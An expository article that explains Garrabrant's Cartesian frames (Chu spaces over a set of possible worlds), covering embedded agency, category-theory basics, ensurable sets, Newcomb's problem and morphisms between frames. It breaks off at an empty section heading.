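# Cartesian frames as Chu spaces over a set of possible worlds

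## The problem of dividing a world into agent and environment

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical model of an agent facing an environment. It consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives the possible world resulting from each pair of options. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research non-profit, introduced the idea in October 2020 in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of twelve posts on an internet forum about AI alignment. Mathematicians had already known the same object for four decades as a Chu space. Garrabrant interpreted it in terms of agency, which raised different questions. His interpretation grew out of dissatisfaction with the usual way of modelling agents.

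### The usual model and its boundary

In the usual model, an agent and an environment exchange signals in cycles. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this the cybernetic agent model. In each cycle, the agent's policy p computes an action from the history of their exchanges. The environment then returns a perception, which depends on that history and the new action. In the simplest case, the environment also follows a fixed function, q, and Hutter pictures p and q as two computing machines that share a pair of tapes. Each machine writes on the tape that the other reads, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The boundary between agent and environment is sharp because only the symbols on the shared tapes cross it.

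Hutter remarks that the two parties are formally alike up to this point. He breaks the symmetry by splitting each perception into an ordinary observation and a reward, a number whose total over time the agent must maximise. His AIXI is an ideal agent that pursues this goal without knowing its environment. It considers every computable environment, each represented by a program, and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler environments count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. The underlying model is still in use. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines agents and environments relative to an interface, which consists of a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, and notes that swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent.

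One of Garrabrant's two complaints about such models is that they take the agent, the environment and the channel between them as primitive. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) had already argued this point in *Embedded Agency*, using two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and no fixed list of inputs and outputs separates her from it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. Real agents are embedded, but AIXI is dualistic. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind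 from matter, because AIXI acts on its environment from outside with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite.

Treating the agent as separate from its environment causes several problems. The guarantees for AIXI assume that the true environment is among those it considers, and these must be computable in a sense that AIXI itself is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among them, so the guarantees no longer apply. It also becomes unclear what a choice is. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, does the decision of one control both? For Demski and Garrabrant, that depends on where one draws the line around "yourself". An agent may also know itself well enough to be certain that it will not take action A. A common way to evaluate A is to calculate the probability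 of a good result B given A, which is P(A and B) divided by P(A), but this agent would have to divide zero by zero.

The boundary can also be unclear in less exotic cases. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) use Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which is part of the person for some purposes and part of the surroundings for others. They also cite work by Jiang on a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. The agent can be taken to be the whole network or only its last few layers, and this choice changes even central quantities such as the optimal policy. Abel and colleagues conclude that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. They work in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, and do not cite Garrabrant, so their paper is some independent evidence that the complaint is fair.

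Garrabrant also objects that these models take the division of the world into variables as given, with no way to divide it differently or describe it in less detail. In the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for example, each variable is a node in a diagram, and arrows show which variables influence which. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Garrabrant says that if X and X′ carry exactly the same information, he sees no sense in asking whether a third variable Y depends on X or on X′, yet whoever draws the diagram has to choose. The problem becomes more pressing when agents think ahead. Filan's example is a Go player who predicts what a move will lead to, makes the move because of the prediction, and so brings about the predicted result. If the prediction depends on the result, the arrows form a circle, which is not allowed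 in Pearl's diagrams. Garrabrant suspects that such circles come from confusing a variable with a less detailed version of itself, in this case the actual future with the player's prediction of it. A theory of agency would then have to work at several levels of detail at once, but the part of Pearl's theory that Garrabrant most values does not allow variables that are functions of other variables.

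### A first-person view of a set of worlds

Garrabrant's alternative starts with only a set W of possible worlds, which describes the ways things might go from a third-person view. A frame adds a first-person view by specifying what is up to the agent and what is up to the environment. In the deterministic case of Hutter's model, each policy p together with each environment q yields exactly one history of actions and perceptions. If we ignore the cycles and tapes and keep only this map from pairs to histories, we have a frame.

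Garrabrant's example has four possible worlds, which differ in whether it rains and whether a walker carries an umbrella. In one frame, the walker chooses whether to carry the umbrella and the environment determines whether it rains. If the walker can check the weather first, the frame has four agent options instead of two, because it adds "carry it only if it rains" and "carry it only if it is sunny". A bystander's frame has a single agent option, and the environment determines everything. Another frame treats the walker and the weather as one agent that determines both the umbrella and the rain. All of these are frames over the same set of worlds W, and the formalism does not favor any of them.

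Any function from pairs of options to worlds counts as a frame, and Garrabrant supplies no test for which frames pick out something that deserves to be called an agent. (Abel and colleagues, who would add criteria for the source of an action, for goals and for adaptation, also leave the choice among their own frames open.) Garrabrant also takes an agent's freedom to choose among its options as basic, so the theory does not solve the problem of the agent that is certain not to take A. It lists A as an option without explaining what makes it one. Within any one frame, the agent is as separate from the environment as in Hutter's model, but the separation now belongs to a description, and one can compare descriptions.

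*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) explains that each frame is one way of dividing up the world, and that it is called Cartesian because the agent within it is formally separate from the environment. The paper, published in September 2021, presents part of the theory to philosophers. The original posts appeared between 22 October and 11 November 2020. Decision theorists mostly ask which of the available acts is best, while the paper offers a way to study the sets of acts themselves and how they change with the level of description. For example, a corporation is a single agent at one level and a sales department, a finance department and so on at another.

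In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides of a talk from the first week of the series, Garrabrant (2020) lists three "conceptual parents": Hutter's agent model, Pearl's causality and game theory. He developed frames in the hope of replacing Hutter's model. Their form comes from game theory, where a game is written either as a tree, which shows who moves when and with what knowledge, or as a table with a row for each strategy of one player and a column for each strategy of the other. A frame is such a table with possible worlds in the cells instead of payoffs. The method comes from Pearl, who infers something like time and causation from the joint probabilities of many variables. Garrabrant similarly wants to start with the bare table and recover as much of the tree as he can.

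By the summer of 2021, Garrabrant had moved on to finite factored sets, a theory of time and abstraction, and he hoped to transfer much of the earlier work to it. Others have occasionally used Cartesian frames since. For example, *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) adopts them as a middle ground between dualistic and embedded models.

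### The vocabulary of category theory

Much of the theory of frames uses the language of category theory, which *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (Abramsky and Tzevelekos, 2011) describes as a generalised theory of functions. Category theory studies mathematical objects through the maps between them, not through their contents.

A *category* consists of objects and *arrows*, or morphisms. Each arrow f runs from an object X to an object Y, written f: X → Y. Any two arrows f: X → Y and g: Y → Z have a *composite* g ∘ f: X → Z, read "g after f". Composition must be associative, so that h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f, and every object X must have an identity arrow id_X, such that f ∘ id_X = f = id_Y ∘ f for every f: X → Y.

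The standard example of a category is **Set**, whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions. Let f send Monday and Tuesday to rain and Wednesday to sun, and let g send rain to umbrella and sun to hat. Then g ∘ f sends Monday and Tuesday to umbrella and Wednesday to hat. In other categories, arrows need not be functions. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 2, … form a category with exactly one arrow from m to n if m ≤ n and none otherwise. These arrows compose because m ≤ n and n ≤ k imply m ≤ k.

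An *isomorphism* is an arrow i: X → Y that has an inverse, meaning an arrow j: Y → X such that j ∘ i = id_X and i ∘ j = id_Y. In **Set** the isomorphisms are the bijections, the functions that match the elements of two sets one to one. So g is an isomorphism and f is not, since f sends Monday and Tuesday to the same element and no function can undo that. Isomorphic objects are interchangeable for most purposes.

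The *opposite* of a category C, written C^op, is C with every arrow reversed. It has the same objects, and an arrow from Y to X in C^op is by definition an arrow from X to Y in C. For example, f runs from days to weather in **Set**, so it runs from weather to days in **Set**^op. This only relabels the two ends of f and does not invert the function, which would be impossible. Opposites are useful because every definition or theorem about categories in general yields another with the arrows reversed.

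A *functor* F is a map from one category to another. It assigns to each object X an object FX, and to each arrow f: X → Y an arrow Ff: FX → FY, so that F(g ∘ f) = Fg ∘ Ff and identities go to identities. The powerset functor, from **Set** to itself, sends each set to the set of its subsets, and each function to the function that acts on a subset element by element. If f sends Monday and Tuesday to rain and Wednesday to sun, the powerset functor turns f into a function that sends {Monday, Tuesday} to {rain} and {Monday, Wednesday} to {rain, sun}. Applying g to the members of {rain, sun} gives {umbrella, hat}, and applying g ∘ f to the members of {Monday, Wednesday} gives the same set.

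An object is *initial* if exactly one arrow runs from it to each object, and *terminal* if exactly one arrow runs to it from each object. In **Set** the empty set is initial, because the empty function is the only function from it to any given set. Any one-element set is terminal, because a function into {sun} must send every element to sun. All one-element sets are isomorphic, and in any category, any two initial objects are isomorphic, as are any two terminal objects. If I and I′ are both initial, there is an arrow from I to I′ and another back. Their composite runs from I to I, where the only arrow is the identity, and likewise for I′, so the two arrows are inverses. Some categories lack such objects. *An Introduction to Categorical Proof Theory* (2024) mentions the category of non-empty sets, which has no initial object because every non-empty set has at least two functions into {rain,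 sun}.

The *product* of A and B is an object A × B with an arrow to A and an arrow to B, called the projections. For any object C with arrows s: C → A and t: C → B, there must be exactly one arrow from C to A × B that gives s and t when composed with the projections. In **Set**, the product is the set of ordered pairs. If s maps each day to its weather and t maps each day to whether the walker went out, the arrow into the product maps each day to the pair of both facts.

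Reversing the arrows gives the *coproduct* A + B, which has an arrow from A and an arrow from B. For any s: A → C and t: B → C, exactly one arrow from A + B to C agrees with s on A and with t on B. In **Set**, the coproduct is the disjoint union, which keeps the elements of the two sets separate even where they coincide, so {rain, sun} + {rain, sun} has four elements. A function out of the disjoint union is defined by cases. Among the numbers ordered by ≤, the product of 3 and 5 is their greatest lower bound, 3, and the coproduct is their least upper bound, 5. A product is defined by its arrows and need not involve multiplication.

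The category **Set** does not have the same structure as its opposite. Only the empty set has a function into the empty set. If **Set** had the same structure as its opposite, the reversed statement would also hold, so a one-element set would have functions only into one-element sets. But {sun} has two functions into {rain, sun}. Garrabrant shows that the category of frames over a fixed set W, by contrast, is isomorphic to its opposite. Exchanging agent and environment gives the isomorphism.

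## Definition of a Cartesian frame

### The triple and its matrix

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets and · is a function from A × E to W. The elements of A are the agent options, and the elements of E are the environment options. The function · is the evaluation map, which sends each pair (a, e) to a possible world a · e.

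If A and E are finite, the frame can be written as a matrix with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option, and the world a · e in row a and column e. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the frame as a generalised decision matrix, after the tables in which decision theorists set acts against states of the environment. Either set may also be infinite or empty.

The evaluation map can be any function from A × E to W, so one world may fill several cells and some worlds may fill none. With two agent options, two environment options and four worlds, each of the four cells can hold any of the four worlds, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. Four of these put the same world in every cell. The name "frame" partly alludes to this freedom. In linear algebra, a frame generalises a basis by allowing redundant vectors, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* compares this to a product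 A × E in which several pairs may map to the same world.

### The umbrella frames

Take the four worlds of the umbrella example and call them ur, us, nr and ns, where u means that the walker has an umbrella, n that the walker has none, r that it rains and s that the sun shines. A walker who must decide without seeing the weather has two options, which give the *blind* frame:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
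| carry | ur | us |
| don't carry | nr | ns |

If the walker looks out of the window first, the matrix gains two rows, because each row is a whole policy that specifies what the walker does in every column. There are two things to see and two possible responses to each, so there are 2² = 4 policies. A walker who could distinguish three kinds of weather would have 2³ = 8. The first two columns of the table below form this *sighted* frame. Adding the last column gives the *meteor* frame.

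| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | ur | us | m |
| don't carry | nr | ns | m |
| carry only if it rains | ur | ns | m |
| carry only if it is sunny | nr | us | m |

Garrabrant determines what the walker can observe from the frame's rows, since no part of the sighted frame is labelled as an observation. He calls a set S of worlds *observable* if, for any two agent options a₀ and a₁, some agent option a has the same result as a₀ in every column where a leads into S, and the same result as a₁ in every other column. Let S be the set of rainy worlds, {ur, nr}. If a₀ is "carry" and a₁ is "don't carry", the required option is "carry only if it rains". The sighted frame has a row for this option, but the blind frame doesn't, so the blind frame's agent cannot observe rain.

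Whether an option looks simple or compound depends on the labels. Here "carry" looks simple and "carry only if it rains" looks compound. If we start instead from "match the umbrella to the rain" and "do the opposite", "carry" becomes the compound policy of matching in the rain and doing the opposite in the sun. The matrix is the same either way, and Garrabrant favours neither description.

In the meteor column, a meteor hits the earth before the walker's birth. This requires a fifth world, m, in which there is no fact about the walker's umbrella. The walker does not exist in m, but the evaluation map covers every pair, so each row still needs an entry in this column, and all four entries are m. A row has to be understood as what the walker would do if the walker existed. One odd consequence is that the agent can "observe" the meteor, since all the rows agree in that column and the definition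 of observability therefore holds trivially.

### What the rows and columns stand for

Garrabrant describes the elements of A as ways the agent can choose to be, and avoids calling them actions or outputs. The set A represents the agent before it chooses, and a single element represents the agent after it has chosen. The distinction matters in the sighted frame. When it is sunny, "don't carry" and "carry only if it rains" both lead to the world ns, where the walker is out without an umbrella. The two options differ only in what the walker would have done in the rain. An action happens in a world, but ns does not determine which option the walker took.

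The word "output" also leaves unclear where the agent stops. For example, a speaker's output could be the movement of the mouth or the words. A row avoids this ambiguity because it pairs each environment option with an entire world, which includes the mouth, the words and their effects.

The elements of E can represent either the choices of another party, such as an opponent's strategies in a game, or the agent's uncertainty. The weather is an example of uncertainty, since nobody chooses it and the walker does not know which column is the actual one. On this reading, a column is a hypothesis about, in Garrabrant's words, "what the world is as a function of my behavior". The meteor column is the hypothesis that the walker's behaviour makes no difference. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but some questions make sense on only one. One can ask what an opponent wants, for example,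 but Garrabrant finds it a bit weird to give the environment a utility function.

Each column e is a function from A to W that sends a to a · e, and each row a is a function from E to W that sends e to a · e. One can therefore write a frame as a collection of functions from E to W, one for each agent option. There are 4² = 16 functions from {rain, sun} to the four umbrella worlds. The sighted frame consists of the four that send rain to a rainy world and sun to a sunny one, and the blind frame consists of two of those four.

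Conversely, any set F of functions from E to W gives a frame (F, E, ·) with f · e = f(e). Converting a frame to a set of functions and back merges agent options with identical rows, because a set cannot contain the same function twice. A multiset, which also counts how often each member occurs, keeps the duplicates and loses only the names of the options. (The theory of biextensional equivalence covers whether duplicate rows matter.) Writing a frame as a collection of functions also hides the symmetry of the definition, because it treats agent options as functions and environment options as their inputs. Environment options would work equally well as functions from A to W.

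### Image and ensurable sets

The *image* of a frame is the set of worlds that appear somewhere in its matrix:

Image(C) = {w ∈ W : a · e = w for some a ∈ A and some e ∈ E}.

The blind and sighted frames both have the image {ur, us, nr, ns}, which is all of W. The meteor frame has the image {ur, us, nr, ns, m}. If we treat the blind matrix as a frame over these five worlds, its image is still {ur, us, nr, ns}, because no pair of options produces m. The image shows which worlds can occur but not whether the agent or the environment determines which one does, so it does not distinguish the blind walker from the sighted one.

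Ensurable sets do tell them apart. A set S of worlds is *ensurable* if some agent option leads into S whatever the environment does:

Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : there is an a ∈ A such that a · e ∈ S for all e ∈ E}.

In the matrix, this means that at least one row has all its entries in S. In the blind frame, the row "carry" lies inside {ur, us} and the row "don't carry" lies inside {nr, ns}, so both sets are ensurable. Any larger set that contains an ensurable set is also ensurable, since the same row lies inside it. This adds {ur, us, nr}, {ur, us, ns}, {nr, ns, ur}, {nr, ns, us} and W itself, for a total of seven ensurable sets.

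The sighted walker can also ensure {ur, ns}, the set of worlds where the umbrella matches the rain, and {nr, us}, where it does not. The blind walker has one row that leads into {ur, ns} if it rains and another that leads there if the sun shines, but ensuring the set requires a single row that works for all columns. Of the six pairs of worlds, even the sighted walker cannot ensure {ur, nr} or {us, ns}, since the walker cannot make it rain or shine.

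Garrabrant's slides list every ensurable set of the three frames. The table below gives the number of ensurable sets for each frame and lists the minimal ones; the rest are their supersets. It also includes the bystander's frame and the frame that treats the walker and the weather as a single agent.

| Frame | Rows × columns | Smallest ensurable sets | Number of ensurable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
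| Blind | 2 × 2 | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | 7 |
| Sighted | 4 × 2 | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} | 9 |
| Meteor | 4 × 3 | {ur, us, m}, {nr, ns, m}, {ur, ns, m}, {nr, us, m} | 9 |
| Bystander | 1 × 4 | W | 1 |
| Walker and weather | 4 × 1 | {ur}, {us}, {nr}, {ns} | 15 |

Adding a row never makes an ensurable set unensurable, but adding a column can. Once the meteor is possible, the walker can no longer ensure {ur, us}, because every row contains m. The walker can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which means carrying an umbrella unless there is a meteor. Garrabrant calls a set *controllable* if the agent can ensure both the set and its complement. The blind walker controls two sets and the sighted walker controls four. The walker in the meteor frame controls none, because every ensurable set must contain m, and m cannot belong to both a set and its complement.

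By definition, an agent with no options cannot ensure any set, not even W. If the agent has at least one option but the environment has none, the agent can ensure every subset of W, including the empty set, because there is no column in which a row's outcome could fall outside the set.

Ensurable sets are also closer than rows to what some philosophers mean by an act. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, for whom an act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. If a proposition is the set of worlds where it holds, Jeffrey's definition describes an ensurable set. The blind walker can make "I carry an umbrella" true at will, and also the weaker "I carry an umbrella or it rains".

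### Newcomb's problem

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce the matrix with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. With amounts of money as the worlds, the frame is:

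| | opaque box full | opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) sets out the conflict that Nozick found between two accepted principles. The dominance principle favours a strategy that does better whatever the other party does, so it recommends taking both boxes, which yields $1,000 more in either case. The expected-utility principle weighs each outcome by its probability. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, it recommends taking one box, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

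If the predictor is never wrong, the outcomes $0 and $1,001,000 cannot occur. *Fake options in Newcomb's problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore replaces these two cells with "not possible" and calls it an epistemic failure to consider them. The resulting table is not a Cartesian frame, because the evaluation map must assign a world to every pair of agent and environment options. Deleting a row or a column does not help, since each also contains an outcome that can occur. A Cartesian frame thus requires that any agent option can occur together with any environment option. A commenter on the post objects that decision theory has to consider impossible things. The objection has some merit, since an agent that compares two options will take only one of them, but it does not follow that the choice and the contents of the box must vary independently.

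A Cartesian frame can represent Newcomb's problem in two ways. The first keeps all four cells, including the two in which the predictor errs. This frame satisfies the definition but doesn't represent the predictor as perfect. The second redraws the boundary between agent and environment options. If a column is a function from the agent's options to worlds, a perfect predictor is a single column, with $1,000,000 in the row for taking one box and $1,000 in the row for taking both. The agent can ensure that it gets $1,000,000 in this frame, whereas the best it can ensure in the four-cell frame is at least $1,000, by taking both boxes.

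Fourny (2014) attributes people's disagreement over Newcomb's problem to the same difference. People who take both boxes assume that the prediction would have been the same whatever they chose, while people who take one assume that it depends on their choice. Fourny compares the first assumption to Cournot competition, in which firms set their output while treating their rivals' output as fixed, and suggests that this habit of thought may be why most game theorists take both boxes. Each assumption has its own frame, and the theory provides no way to choose between them, so it does not solve Newcomb's problem.

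The frame is harder to define if the agent and the predictor can each respond to the other. Suppose the agent can see into the opaque box, and one of its policies is to take both boxes if the opaque box is full and only the opaque box if it is empty. No world is consistent with both this policy and the perfect predictor. If the opaque box is full, the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor should have left it empty. If it is empty, the agent takes only that box, so the predictor should have filled it. The cell for this pair therefore has no natural entry. The opposite policy, taking one box if the opaque box is full and both if it is empty, is consistent with two worlds, but the cell can hold only one. A frame can have an agent that responds to the box or a predictor that responds to the agent, but if it has every policy of both kinds, some cells need an arbitrary entry.

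### Probability, utility, time and conduct

A frame does not include probabilities, so the 99% used to calculate the expected values of $990,000 and $11,000 is not part of the triple. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding a probability measure over environments to future work, and note that one is needed to express the claim that an agent maximises expected utility. Newcomb's problem suggests that the result would depend heavily on the choice of columns. If the columns are "full" and "empty", then under any single probability distribution over them, taking both boxes has an expected value exactly $1,000 higher. If one column is a predictor that is right about either choice and another is a predictor that is wrong about either, probabilities of 99% and 1% produce the original expected values of $990,000 and $11,000.

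Utility is also absent, though Garrabrant and colleagues expect it to be easier to add. W may itself be a set of utilities, or one can apply a utility function to each cell of the matrix, which is a simple case of moving to a less detailed set of worlds. The options and worlds may be snapshots of a moment or processes that last for years. The triple does not specify which, and the definition does not assume that the agent is an object that persists. If a frame covers a year, each row is a policy for the whole year, and the agent can observe, in Garrabrant's sense, only what it can already take into account when it first acts.

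A frame implies nothing about what the agent will or ought to do. The blind frame, for example, is the same for a walker who always carries an umbrella and for one who never does. Garrabrant aims to build a calculus of what an agent could do, to which others might later add preferences and predictions of behaviour.

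## Morphisms between frames

The sighted walker has both of the blind walker's options and two more. This comparison is easy because the two frames have the same columns. A *morphism* is a way to relate two frames over W whose agent and environment options may be quite different.

### Definition and composition

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same set W. A morphism from C to D consists of two functions, g: A → B and h: F → E. For every agent option a of C and every environment option f of D, they must satisfy

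a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f.

The function g maps the agent options of C to those of D, while h goes in the other direction, mapping the environment options of D to those of C. Neither matrix has a cell for an agent option a of C paired with an environment option f of D. One can either translate f into h(f) and look up the new pair in C, or translate a into g(a) and look up the new pair in D. The equation, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the adjointness condition, requires both lookups to give the same world.

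Their example is a driver who chooses between a seaside road and a highway. The worlds are numbers that measure how much she likes the outcome. The highway is always worth 5. The seaside road is worth 7 in sunshine, 5 when clouds spoil the view, and 1 in rain, which also makes her late. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather. Her old frame C consists of the first two rows below, and her new frame D has all three.

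| | rain | clouds | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

One morphism from C to D sends each road and each kind of weather to itself. There is no morphism from D to C, because the country road always yields 6 and C contains no 6.

Of the 3² × 3³ = 243 pairs of functions that could be morphisms from C to D, exactly one other pair qualifies. It sends both roads to the highway and all three kinds of weather to clouds. Under clouds both roads in C are worth 5, and the highway in D is worth 5 in any weather, so both sides of the equation always equal 5. This morphism discards nearly everything about the driver's situation, so we should not read too much into the mere existence of a morphism.

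Morphisms compose. If (g₀, h₀) runs from C₀ to C₁ and (g₁, h₁) runs from C₁ to C₂, their composite is (g₁ ∘ g₀, h₀ ∘ h₁). The backward functions apply in the opposite order, because an environment option of C₂ has to pass through C₁ to reach C₀. Writing ·₀, ·₁ and ·₂ for the three evaluation maps, we have, for any agent option a of C₀ and environment option e of C₂,

a ·₀ h₀(h₁(e)) = g₀(a) ·₁ h₁(e) = g₁(g₀(a)) ·₂ e.

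The first equality is the condition on (g₀, h₀), and the second is the condition on (g₁, h₁). The identity on C is the pair (id_A, id_E), for which the condition reduces to a · e = a · e. Composition is associative because function composition is. The frames over W and their morphisms therefore form a category, Chu(W).

### Why one function runs backward

One could instead define a morphism as two forward functions, g: A → B and h: E → F, with a · e = g(a) ⋆ h(e). This would also give a category, but we could infer little from its morphisms about what an agent can do. For example, let C be the sighted frame and D the meteor frame, both over the five worlds that include m. Sending every row and column of C to the one with the same name in D satisfies the forward condition. The sighted walker can ensure {ur, us}, but the walker in the meteor frame cannot, because the guarantee fails in the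 meteor column, and h maps no column to it.

The backward function h of a morphism from C to D sends every column of D to some column of C, so whatever the environment of D does, the agent of C has a corresponding situation. There is no morphism from the sighted frame to the meteor frame, because h would have to send the meteor column to a column containing m in the sighted frame, which has none.

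Topology has the same pattern. A topological space is a set of points with a chosen family of subsets, called open sets. A function between two spaces is continuous if the *preimage* of every open set, meaning the set of points that the function sends into it, is open. A space can be written as a matrix with a row for each point, a column for each open set, and entries that record whether the point is in the set. Parente (2024), in *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms*, recalls a result of Steven Vickers that the morphisms between such matrices are exactly the continuous functions, each paired with its preimage map. A morphism therefore maps points forward and open sets backward. Mapping open sets forward to their images would not work in general, because a continuous function need not send open sets to open sets. For instance, a constant function on the real line sends every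 non-empty open set to a single point, which is not open.

### Playing another agent's game

In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a post from his 2020 series, Garrabrant describes a morphism from C to D as an interface through which the agent of C can play the game of D. The agent picks a as it would in C, and g converts this into a move in D. The environment of D picks f, and h converts this into a choice for the environment of C. The adjointness condition guarantees that a and h(f) produce the same world in C as g(a) and f produce in D, so each side can act as if it were still in its own frame.

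Every morphism also produces a frame between C and D. Its agent options are A, its environment options are F, and the world that results from a and f is a · h(f), or equivalently g(a) ⋆ f. The morphism then splits into two steps. The pair (id_A, h) leads from C to the middle frame and replaces only the environment, and (g, id_F) leads from there to D and replaces only the agent. (The set of all morphisms from C to D can itself supply the agent options of a further frame, C⊸D, which belongs with the connectives of linear logic.)

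For the driver's obvious morphism, the middle frame is the same as her old frame, so she drives in the new situation as though she had never heard of the country road. For the other morphism, both rows of the middle frame are 5, 5, 5. The interface puts her on the highway whichever road she picks and shows her clouds whatever the weather. She notices no discrepancy, because she would expect 5 from either road under clouds.

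Garrabrant notes that two large random frames typically have no morphism between them. For example, if all four option sets have ten members, W has four worlds, and g and h are both one-to-one, the morphism condition amounts to 100 equations between separate random entries, each of which holds with probability 1/4.

### Comparing the strength of agents

On Garrabrant's other reading, a morphism from C to D means that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. This is easiest to see if g and h are both one-to-one. One can then treat A as a subset of B and F as a subset of E, so D's agent has at least as many options and faces no more environments. If g or h is not one-to-one, duplicating options can make it so.

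His example is a student the night before a test. If she ignores the test, she gets a C+. If she studies, she may oversleep and do badly; otherwise her grade depends on whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. To fill in the matrix, let the grades for these three outcomes be D, A and B, respectively.

| | oversleeps | typical teacher | demanding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| study | D | A | B |
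| ignore the test | C+ | C+ | C+ |

Yesterday she could also have planned to copy another student's answers for a guaranteed A+, but she decided not to cheat. Yesterday's frame therefore had a third row, with A+ in every column. There is a morphism from today's frame to yesterday's that sends every option to itself, and in this sense she was stronger yesterday.

Now suppose the teacher is demanding and the student finds out. Her informed frame lacks the middle column. There is again a morphism from today's frame, because each remaining column can map to the column of the same name in today's frame. The informed student can copy any strategy of her uninformed self. Garrabrant calls this a "strategy-steal", borrowing the term from game theory. No morphism connects yesterday's frame with the informed frame in either direction. The informed frame contains no A+ to match the row for copying, and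 yesterday's column for the typical teacher contains no D or B to match the informed student's row for studying. Some agents are therefore incomparable under the strength reading.

A stronger agent is not necessarily better off. For example, the informed student has lost her chance of an A. Garrabrant concedes that the columns missing from D may have been good for the agent, but points out that the agent benefits in a zero-sum game, where the environment's preferences are the opposite of the agent's. The best outcome the driver can guarantee rises from 5 to 6 when she learns of the country road.

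What a morphism does preserve is guarantees. If there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D, every set that is ensurable in C is ensurable in D. To prove this, let S be ensurable in C. Some agent option a then satisfies a · e ∈ S for every e in E. Consider the option g(a) in D. For every f in F,

g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) ∈ S,

because h(f) is one of the environment options in E, and a leads into S against all of them. So g(a) ensures S in D.

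The theorem lets us rule out morphisms without checking every pair of functions. The sighted walker can ensure {ur, ns}, the set of worlds where the walker has an umbrella exactly when it rains. The blind walker cannot, so there is no morphism from the sighted frame to the blind one.

One can also express ensurability in terms of morphisms. *Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the main definitions in Garrabrant's series, uses a frame 1_S with a single agent option and an environment that can choose any world in S. A morphism from 1_S to C selects one row of C and sends each column to the world in that row and column. This is possible exactly when the whole row lies in S, so S is ensurable in C if and only if there is a morphism from 1_S to C. Composing this morphism with the one from C to D gives a morphism from 1_S to D, which proves the theorem.

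### The handshake

Two agents can each be at least as strong as the other without being in the same position, so strength is not a single quantity. In Garrabrant's example, the agent and the environment can each offer a hand. If both do, they shake hands and the result is w₁. Otherwise the result is the default world, w₀.

| | offer | don't offer |
|---|---|---|
| offer | w₁ | w₀ |
| don't offer | w₀ | w₀ |

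Call this frame H, and let K be the frame with one agent option, one environment option and the single world w₀. There is a morphism from H to K that sends both agent options of H to the only one in K, and the only environment option of K back to "don't offer". The condition holds because the column "don't offer" contains only w₀. There is also a morphism from K to H that sends the agent's only option to "don't offer", and both environment options of H to the only one in K. Here the condition holds because the row "don't offer" contains only w₀.

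The two frames are still not equivalent in any reasonable sense, since w₁ can occur in H but not in K. Arrows in both directions force m and n to be equal when numbers are ordered by ≤, but they don't force two frames to be isomorphic, because an isomorphism also requires both composites to be identities. Here the composite from K to H and back is the identity on K, but the composite from H to K and back sends every option of H to "don't offer".

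Garrabrant explains each direction. K is H plus a promise from the environment not to offer, which makes K's agent stronger in that the environment has fewer ways to interfere. K is also H plus a commitment by the agent not to offer, which makes H's agent stronger in that it has more options. He concludes that he uses "stronger" for two notions that often agree but can differ.

Any frame with a column that contains only the world w has a morphism to the one-cell frame of w, and the one-cell frame has a morphism to any frame with a row that contains only w. Composing the two gives a morphism from every frame with such a column to every frame with such a row. The driver's odd morphism is such a composite, using the column for clouds in C and the row for the highway in D.

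The last column of the meteor frame contains only m, so the frame has a morphism to the one-cell frame of m, in which a meteor always strikes and the agent has no choice. No morphism runs the other way, because no row of the meteor frame contains only m. On the strength reading, an agent that is certain never to be born is therefore strictly stronger than the walker, who has four policies and is hit in only one column out of three. This makes sense as a claim about guarantees, though it sounds absurd as a claim about power. Every set the walker can ensure contains m, and the one-cell agent can ensure all of those sets as well as {m}. The comparison depends on the worst case, so a single column where every policy leads to m is enough to make the walker weaker, despite the control it has in the other columns.

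### Two boxes

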